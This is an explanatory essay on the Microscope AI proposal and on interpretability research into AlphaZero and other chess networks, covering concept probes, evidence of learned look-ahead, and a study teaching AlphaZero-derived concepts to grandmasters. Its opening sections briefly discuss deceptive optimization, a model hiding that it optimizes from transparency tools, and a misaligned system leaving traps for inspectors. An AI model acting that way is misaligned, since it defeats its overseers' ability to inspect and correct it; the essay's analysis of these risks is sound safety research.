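# Extracting New Knowledge from Trained Models: AlphaZero's Chess Concepts and Microscope AI

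## The Microscope AI proposal and the AlphaZero network

Some AI systems perform particular tasks better than any person can. Microscope AI is a proposal that depends on people being able to learn from such systems by looking inside them. Its proponents would train a model to predict some body of data, study the model's internals to find out what it had learned, and leave the acting to humans.

These models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit the data. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and a person reading the parameters would learn almost nothing. Interpretability is the field that tries to turn those numbers into something people can understand. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives cancer diagnosis as an example of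 what success might bring. A program that diagnoses better than doctors is already useful, but doctors who understood its reasons could combine them with their own ability to generalise, and medicine might advance.

### The proposal and its origin

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes Microscope AI in two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, using transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internals) to check that the model performs no optimization, meaning that it doesn't search for the output or action that best serves some goal. An example of optimization is searching for the planting schedule with the highest crop yield, rather than only forecasting yields. Developers then use such tools to work out what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

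The idea came from Chris Olah and people around him. Olah, an interpretability researcher, led the Clarity team at OpenAI when Hubinger, under the username evhub, described his outlook in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Olah replied under the post that the account was accurate, but added that Nick Cammarata had coined the term and that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. Olah had earlier compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. An observer learns something about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but the remarkable part is what the observer learns about the stars. He thought that a picture of a network's internals can similarly teach people at least as much about the data as about the network.

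People ordinarily use a model for its output, as when they type a sentence into Google Translate and read the translation. A microscope, in Olah's sense, would instead be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that the translation model holds implicitly, and its users might never use it to translate anything.

The argument that Microscope AI is safe starts from the fact that the model takes no actions. An agent, which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can do damage by choosing badly or by pursuing the wrong goal. With Microscope AI, a person makes every choice. Steven Byrnes, commenting on evhub's post, said the important safety feature is instead that the model need not represent the consequences of its own outputs. To manipulate a reader, a system has to predict how its words will change what the reader does. No agent can have this safety feature, because an agent has to predict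 what its actions will do. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, cannot work without predicting the effects of its motor commands.

Byrnes wrote that it was still an open question whether any safe training procedure yields a model of that kind. He imagined a misaligned system leaving traps on its hard drive for whoever came to inspect it. Another commenter, Ofer, observed that a model is a microscope because of how people use it after training. On that view, training it can be as risky as training any other model.

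### What would have to be true

To justify the check for optimization, Hubinger cites an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a perfect predictor could, in the mathematical limit, contain deceptive optimization. Real networks are far from that limit, and Hubinger considers it very much an open question whether the problem would arise in practice.

The check also works only if people can tell modelling from optimization, and Hubinger was unsure whether a sensible distinction exists even in theory. A rich enough model of the world can answer questions about which action is best for an agent in a given situation, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some search for that action. A pure world model would have to exclude such questions, estimate the answers without optimizing, or make them safe in some other way. Even if the distinction exists, the available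 tools must be able to find it in a real network, and early, because a model that began to optimize before anyone could detect it might also begin to hide that it was optimizing.

Training good predictors already looked affordable in 2020, and Hubinger cited the language model GPT-2 as evidence. He left open how expensive it would be to extract their knowledge, which depends on how good the tools for doing so become.

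His main doubt was whether better-informed humans could compete with AI agents. Microscope AI doesn't help with tasks that need fine motor control, or with large numbers of small decisions where hiring a person costs too much. It looks more promising for a small number of high-stakes decisions, as in running a company or directing AI research, because keeping a human in the loop then costs little. It might also teach people enough to build other systems safely. Olah was more pessimistic. According to evhub, he agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was betting mostly on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release.

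### Can a person's understanding hold what a network knows?

Steiner's *Take 1* (2022) raises an objection that applies however good the market for knowledge turns out to be. It argues that a network is far larger than any explanation of it that a person could follow, and that some of what the explanation leaves out contributes to the network's performance. If so, no one will ever fully understand a useful network.

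Steiner's example was InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Researchers can explain how it detects curves, and they might hope to explain next how it detects the shapes of noses, then fur, and eventually how it tells dogs from cats. Steiner expected this effort to stall because large, obvious flows of information account for much of what the network does, but progressively smaller perturbations add to them. If someone tested the finished explanation by trying to swap the network's perception of dogs and cats, Steiner predicted that the swap would be brittle, with information leaking through routes the explanation had missed. Steiner did not test this forecast, but the post mentions a talk showing that most attention heads, which are components of the networks behind language models, have many weak connections.

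A commenter named beren replied that 20% of the circuits probably do 80% of the work, so people could learn most of what matters from a minority of them. Steiner accepted this if "work" means reducing the average prediction error. But a language model's most important abilities may account for only the last hundredth of a bit of that reduction, the part people are least likely to understand.

A bolder reply is that the difference in size is real but not fatal. People could keep only the part of the network's knowledge that they can understand, and act only on a model of the world that they fully understand. This works only if the part they keep is good enough. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher who writes as davidad, calls this assumption the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that developers can train a purely descriptive and predictive model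 that is accurate enough to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that a group of humans understands as well as people understand existing science. davidad thought this plausible but speculative, and has since marked the draft as largely outdated. The reply is also weaker for policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, than for descriptions of the world. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but the best play goes far beyond anything a human understands.

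The objection is a bigger problem for Hubinger's first step than for his second. The first step requires showing that the whole network performs no optimization, and even a small unexplained part could make that claim false. The second step, learning from the model, can succeed with a partial explanation, because one new and correct idea is valuable even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. However, a model's advantage over people might consist of thousands of tiny adjustments, in which case the ideas that are easy to extract could be the ones people already had.

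Unfamiliar concepts may be as much of an obstacle as network size. Olah hypothesized that networks form clearer concepts as they improve to roughly human level, and that beyond this the concepts stay crisp but become alien. In what he called wild speculation, he said that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could grasp them with effort. Daniel Filan, later reviewing evhub's post, saw Go as a natural test. Players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of superhuman programs, but to Filan's knowledge, nobody had yet gained any new Go knowledge from the programs' internals.

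### How AlphaZero works

Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators studied the question in chess using AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. In one study, they searched the network for concepts that humans already had. In another, they extracted concepts they thought were new and taught them to four grandmasters.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72.

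AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each eight by eight like the board. Some grids mark where each kind of piece stands, and others record details such as castling rights and whose turn it is. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it.

From there the position passes through a series of layers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with 20 layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, adds the results of further calculation, and passes the sum on. It holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all, which are called its activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every position. Researchers examine them when they look inside the network.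 A single position produces more than 300,000 activations across the 20 layers.

The top layer produces two outputs. The policy, **p**, gives a probability for each possible next move. The value, *v*, is the expected result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw, and +1 is a win.

AlphaZero chooses moves by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move its policy rates highest. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree, favouring moves that the search has seldom tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to high values so far. At the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the position, and the search includes that value in the averages for the moves along the way. One sequence of moves and positions in the tree is called a rollout. In the training runs that McGrath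 and colleagues studied, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The search then turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which are based on far more calculation than the policy's initial probabilities.

Training pulls the network towards the results of its own search. When a game ends with outcome *z*, the training procedure adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce this quantity:

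*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result, the second penalises differences between the policy and the search's probabilities, and the third penalises large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for training the network. McGrath and colleagues ran this loop for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps so that they could trace when a given piece of knowledge appeared.

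### Why chess, and where it departs from the proposal

People have been recording chess knowledge for centuries, and engine programmers have turned much of it into formulas that score features such as king safety. Researchers therefore have a long list of human concepts to look for in AlphaZero. Since AlphaZero never saw a human game, it cannot have copied any of these concepts from human play. Schut and colleagues point out that claims about chess are also easier to check than claims at the frontier of science or medicine. Elo ratings measure the strength of both humans and machines.

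A chess program can reach superhuman strength through sheer computation, which people cannot copy, so its strength does not guarantee that they can learn anything from it. AlphaZero is more promising than most engines. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength must come from how well its network judges positions and chooses which lines to explore. Still, the claim of superhuman strength applies to the network and search together. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network, which they saw as the intuitive side of the game, while Schut and colleagues drew on both.

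AlphaZero would fail Hubinger's first step. Its network is a predictor in form, since it forecasts results and the move the search will choose, but DeepMind trained it to win, and the search is explicitly optimization. The policy even indicates which action is best for a given player in a given state, which Hubinger thought a pure world model might have to exclude. This makes chess a hard case for answering the size objection, because most of what AlphaZero knows beyond the rules is about how to play well, and that is the kind of knowledge least likely to fit in a human head. The two chess studies can test whether people can extract knowledge from a network and use it, but they were not designed to test whether anyone can certify a model as free of optimization, and they cannot do so.

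## Finding known chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Before people can learn something new from a network, they need some evidence that its activations correspond to anything a person could understand. McGrath and colleagues looked for this evidence in AlphaZero, starting with concepts that chess players already have. They reasoned that if they couldn't find even these in the network, further study would be unlikely to be useful.

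### How the probes work

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. One returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others, such as mobility, return a score. Mobility compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function adds up scores for material (the value of the pieces), king safety, threats and other parts of a position. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure.

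For each concept they trained linear probes, which are simple models that try to predict the concept's value from the activations of a single layer. A probe multiplies each of the layer's 16,384 activations by a weight and adds up the results:

*g*(**z**) = **w**ᵀ**z** + *b*

Here **z** stands for the activations, **w** for the weights and *b* for a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training finds the weights that minimise

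(1/*N*) Σ (*g*(**z**ₙ) − *c*ₙ)² + *λ*(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|)

where *c*ₙ is the concept's true value in the *n*th of *N* positions. The first term measures the probe's errors. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The researchers kept the probes simple on purpose, because a more powerful model might work out the concept for itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

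The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 distinct positions and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored numerical concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scored 0.

A high score could still mislead, since some concepts are easy to compute from the board itself. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw input, to see what difference the network's calculations made. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these probes scored zero. The input already contains all the information about a position, so no layer can add any, but a layer can rearrange it so that a simple model can read it. A rising score measures this change.

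### What the network learned, when and where

McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and for many checkpoints. They plotted each concept's scores against training time and network depth in what they call what-when-where plots. One of the concepts was Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all the parts of its evaluation. The preprint reports an *r*² above 0.75 for this concept from about layer 10, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Scores for many other concepts stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run produced much the same plots.

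Scores for threats, and for Stockfish's bonus for particular combinations of pieces, peaked early in the network and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information as an intermediate step and then discard it, or later layers may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A few concepts scored near zero in every layer, and many of the weakest results involved pawns. The network may still represent these concepts, because the L1 penalty lowers the scores of any concept whose evidence is spread over many squares, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece.

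The probes' errors were also informative. The researchers took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 and examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The likely explanation is that AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to, because Stockfish extends its search until a series of captures is over. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, and they did not tune the cutoff for outliers.

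To see how the concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output from a weighted sum of concepts. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn after about 128,000 training steps. With broader concepts, material predicted the value early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, reached a similar view before seeing these results, by reading games between versions saved at different points in training. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely, the 32,000-step version had largely corrected this, and later versions improved mainly in king safety.

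Unlike human players, AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves over time. The spread (entropy) of its first-move probabilities fell from 4.32 bits, when all 20 legal moves were equally likely, to an average of 2.86 bits. For human players, it rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded before 1800, when nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose because the human records come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

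More importantly for anyone hoping to learn from a network, AlphaZero's opening preferences can differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Of four training runs, two gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the alternative more than 85%. Someone who studied only one run might have mistaken a preference that arose by chance in training for evidence that one reply is better.

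### What a successful probe proves

A probe can show that information about a concept is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it. The probe might even have detected something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that testing on new positions shows that any such stand-in is at least reliable, though it can't show whether the network is computing the concept itself. The usual remedy is to change the concept and observe the effect, which is awkward in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the activations instead, but this might push the network into a state it never normally enters and make its output meaningless.

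The value predictions help a little because they connect concepts to an output, but they are also correlations. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) found that a concept's probing results correlated only moderately with its importance. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to which concepts matter most to a network's decisions.

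No clear score marks a concept as present, either. McGrath and colleagues put more weight on sharp rises between layers or checkpoints than on any single number. Scores for broad concepts are especially hard to interpret. A low score for threats, for example, could mean that the network doesn't detect them or that it values them differently from Stockfish. In this case, high scores for narrower concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, are evidence that the network does detect threats.

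Chess may be an unusually easy place to find human concepts, since few other fields could supply more than a hundred ready-made functions to test. "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" argues that the result matters beyond chess because of how AlphaZero was trained. Earlier networks with recognisable concepts had learned from human-made data, which might have put the concepts there. AlphaZero learned without such data, so the paper concludes that researchers can expect to find human concepts in a broader range of systems. That seems right, but it doesn't address fields where human concepts are poor or hard to write down.

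Later work on a different network also gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes detected concepts such as knight outposts with about 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy usually fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards alien representations. The evidence for memorisation is thin, since they had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept and a probe trained on ordinary chess may transfer badly. Some concepts also became harder to detect in AlphaZero's deeper layers, and the same competing explanations apply here.

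### Looking without a list of concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. As a first step past this limit, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which finds recurring patterns in activations without a list of concepts. The method approximates each square's 256 activations in a layer as a weighted sum of 36 patterns, called factors, which are the same for every square and position. The factors and weights cannot be negative, so factors can add to one another but never cancel each other out.

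Across the 20 layers this gave 720 factors, and the researchers could interpret some of them. One in layer 3 appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another, in layer 18, seemed to mark good squares for the player to move to. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The probes had also stopped improving in those layers, so the study gives a much clearer picture of the early part of the network than of the part closest to choosing a move.

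Newer methods have gone further on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they treat each square of the board much as a language model treats a word. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained substitute layers that imitate the network's own but use only a few of their many features at a time. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. One type of feature averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

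Lin and colleagues also suppressed features to see how the move probabilities changed, which tests whether the network uses a feature as well as whether the feature is present. In one position White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked another move higher. They traced this ranking to features that gave too much weight to a defensive pawn. *Chessformer* (2026) reports a similar analysis of another chess network, Maia-3, in which many features matched forks and pins and responded most strongly on the squares involved.

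With these methods, researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance, but they still have to recognise what a feature means. Lin and colleagues checked their interpretations against hand-written rules, for example by testing whether a feature is active on squares a bishop can reach. A feature that matches no human idea would fail every such check, however useful it was to the network. Finding concepts that humans lack requires a different test, which Schut and colleagues later tried to develop.

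### Do chess networks look ahead?

Hubinger's version of Microscope AI requires a model that performs no optimization. In chess, optimization means looking ahead through possible moves and choosing the line that turns out best. In principle, AlphaZero's tree search could have done all of this without the network doing any.

McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network itself looks ahead. Probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and they became more accurate all the way through the network. The 12 positions with a vulnerable queen also suggest some lookahead. The evidence is modest because it covers only a move or so, and a network might recognise many mating patterns without following any moves.

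Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, made a much stronger case using Leela's policy network with the search switched off. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had a single best line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's follow-up. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the follow-up while still choosing the first move.

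They tested this by changing the board slightly, usually by adding or removing a piece, and copying the resulting activations for one square at a time into a run on the original board. In a middle layer, doing this to the square where the follow-up move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

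The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting a single number in it to zero could reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, a probe predicted the follow-up's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The first two experiments avoid the main weakness of probing because they intervene on the network.

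Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, a process they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good first moves, disrupting the later part of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves. He could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

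Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it does not always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the late layers favoured safer moves, and the correct move was usually a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations away from this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is encouraging for learning from a model's internals, because anyone who looked only at the output would have missed solutions that the network had already found.

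The findings are less encouraging for the no-optimization condition. Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learned to predict the results of searches. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, but doing so evidently helped it predict. A model trained only to predict may therefore still learn something resembling search. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found a hint of this in an image generator trained to draw a good move on a picture of a chessboard. The model's activations also contained information about the opponent's reply and the follow-up, although it was trained to draw only the first move. This result comes from probes, which don't show whether the model uses the information.

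Training favored looking ahead unusually strongly in these networks, because they were all learning to produce good moves and Leela's was learning to imitate a search procedure. It would favor looking ahead less in a model of ocean currents, but might do so nearly as much in a model of markets or politics, because the people being modeled make plans. Looking ahead in chess is also very different from pursuing goals in the world, and would not by itself make a model dangerous.

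Optimization is harder to check for in a model when nobody knows what form it would take. Jenner and colleagues knew what look-ahead in chess should involve, had the correct lines of play to compare against, and chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, but they still could not describe the algorithm the network uses. Meeting Hubinger's condition is more difficult, because it requires showing that no such algorithm exists anywhere in the model.

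## Finding new chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract chess ideas that people lack and teach them to some of the world's best players. They write *M* for what machines know and *H* for what humans know, so *M*−*H* is the knowledge that only machines have. This includes new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas, but not the advantage machines get from sheer calculation.

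In this study, a concept is a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass to another and that helps the recipient with a task. The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, called a concept vector. They acknowledge that they could therefore miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way.

### From a disagreement to a vector

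The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions' policies ranked different moves first. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas behind these disagreements late in training, so they are more likely to be advanced.

They then ran AlphaZero's search on these positions and compared the rollout it chose with one it rejected. If a concept explains the choice, its vector should give each position in the chosen rollout a higher score than the matching position in the rejected one. The score is a weighted sum of activations, as in a linear probe. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector with the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

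minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ for every step *t* ≤ *T*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen and rejected rollouts, and *T* is the length of the rollouts. As with the L1 penalty on the probes, minimising ‖**v**‖₁ pushes most weights to zero. The researchers also added rejected rollouts that branch off later in the chosen line, to reduce noise. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

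As printed, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros. It gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies the condition, and has the smallest possible total weight. Schut and colleagues say in the preprint's appendix that they used a standard solver, but not how they excluded this solution. They obtained other vectors, so they must have imposed another condition. A common choice is a margin, which requires the chosen rollout's score to be higher by at least 1 in each comparison.

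Suppose a layer has only two activations. The chosen rollout's activations minus the rejected one's are (2, −1) at the first step and (1, 0.5) at the second. With a margin of 1, the weights (*a*, *b*) must satisfy 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1 and *a* + 0.5*b* ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest total weight is (1, 0). The first activation is higher in the chosen rollout at both steps, so it can separate the two rollouts on its own. The second is lower at the first step and higher at the second, and gets no weight.

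The researchers found many of their concepts in layer 19, which has 16,384 activations, probably far more than the number of comparisons that one position's rollouts supply. If so, many different vectors would fit the comparisons, and finding one is weak evidence that AlphaZero has a corresponding idea. Schut and colleagues expected some candidates to be familiar concepts and others to apply to only a single position, so they used two filters to remove both kinds.

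### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

For the first filter, the researchers searched for other positions where the same vector scored AlphaZero's chosen rollout above a rejected one at every step. These positions are the concept's prototypes, and each works as a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest that agreed with the teacher's preferred move on less than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

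Students that trained on prototypes improved more than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. This may be partly because the researchers chose a student that disagreed with its teacher on most of the prototypes, so it probably had more to learn from them than from random positions. Students that trained on prototypes also improved more when tested on random positions, which suggests that they learned something broader than one concept.

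This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, a figure that the paper attributes to the 20% rule for choosing the student.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The rank was also higher for AlphaZero's games in a layer that feeds the policy. The researchers searched for concepts in these two layers.

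AlphaZero's games might simply contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw input had a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730). This only partly addresses the concern, because any large collection of games will have nearly every piece on nearly every square at some point. Two collections can therefore have similar input ranks even if they combine the pieces very differently.

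To score each concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from the main directions in each set of games. They kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than those from human games, however many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 survived both filters.

The novelty test favours AlphaZero's games because the vectors came from positions in those games. A concept could also pass the test even if some people already know it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, but argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

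### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's concepts, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well. The published scores are anonymous.

Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all, and usually saw four puzzles per concept in each of the three phases. In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and the continuations from its search. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours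 for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

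One puzzle from the first phase shows what the players had to find. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter for Black's king, which soon moves to that side of the board.

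The difference matters a few moves later, when Black moves a knight and exposes White's queen to capture by a bishop. White lets the queen go, taking the knight and then the bishop, which by the usual count gives up 9 points of material for 6. White still has the better position with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. AlphaZero's odd bishop move therefore prepares a queen sacrifice that would otherwise fail.

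Chess players already know the general idea of provoking a weakness. Schut and colleagues consider this use potentially novel because the sacrifice brings a long-term advantage rather than an immediate gain. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that players often know an idea and notice it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something in the calculation. If so, the grandmasters' mistakes would reflect AlphaZero's greater calculating power, which Schut and colleagues excluded from their definition of superhuman knowledge. But an hour of study is unlikely to have made a top grandmaster much better at calculating, so the improvement needs another explanation. The players may have learned the concepts, or just become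 more willing to take strange moves seriously.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much the average is likely to vary by chance. These figures would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but the paper's other results appear to rule out a standard error that small.

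The players solved 11 more puzzles in the third phase than in the first, across 13 concepts. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The most even distribution that fits these totals is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which has a standard deviation of 1.14 and a standard error of 0.32 (1.14/√13). Any less even distribution would have a larger standard error, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

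A result of that size would still be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02) if the 13 concepts were independent. But only four people supplied the answers, and one of them accounted for 5 of the 11 extra solutions, so the concepts are not fully independent. A cruder test that counts only the 8 rises and 2 falls gives a *p*-value of about 0.11. Some improvement is likely, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

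The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the statistics. The researchers compared AI students that trained on prototypes with others that trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied a comparable set of other AlphaZero puzzles. The players could have improved because they had warmed up, because the second phase taught them to expect counterintuitive moves, or because they happened to get easier puzzles in the third phase.

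Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of priming could explain part of the gain, but argue that top players should be less susceptible than weaker ones because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but these players initially missed three-quarters of the solutions, so they had plenty of room to adjust to AlphaZero's style. The researchers attribute the number of participants to wanting experts at the limit of human knowledge, and say readers should treat the results only as a proof of concept.

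An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is stronger than any human, so its choice is a reasonable standard. But a player could score better by learning to predict AlphaZero without understanding why its moves work. The study did not measure whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or played better chess because of them.

The players' comments give some evidence of understanding. They could follow AlphaZero's plans and called some of the moves new or unnatural. But no one can check whether they learned a particular concept, because the method does not describe its concepts in words. Schut and colleagues loosely summarize the bishop puzzle's concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares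 a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The researchers concede that the connection between the two puzzles is not immediately clear.

They also graphed how the concept relates to ones that already have names. The graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is a useful hint but far from a definition. The researchers consider the lack of a description partly unavoidable, since any description would have to use words for existing ideas. This may be true, but without a description there is no way to tell a new concept from a group of difficult positions that happen to share a direction in the network.

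### What the network's internals contributed

The grandmasters saw chess positions, AlphaZero's moves and lines from its search, all of which a player could get by using AlphaZero in the ordinary way. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose and group the positions, but they never showed the players the concept vectors. The players had to work out the ideas for themselves from AlphaZero's outputs.

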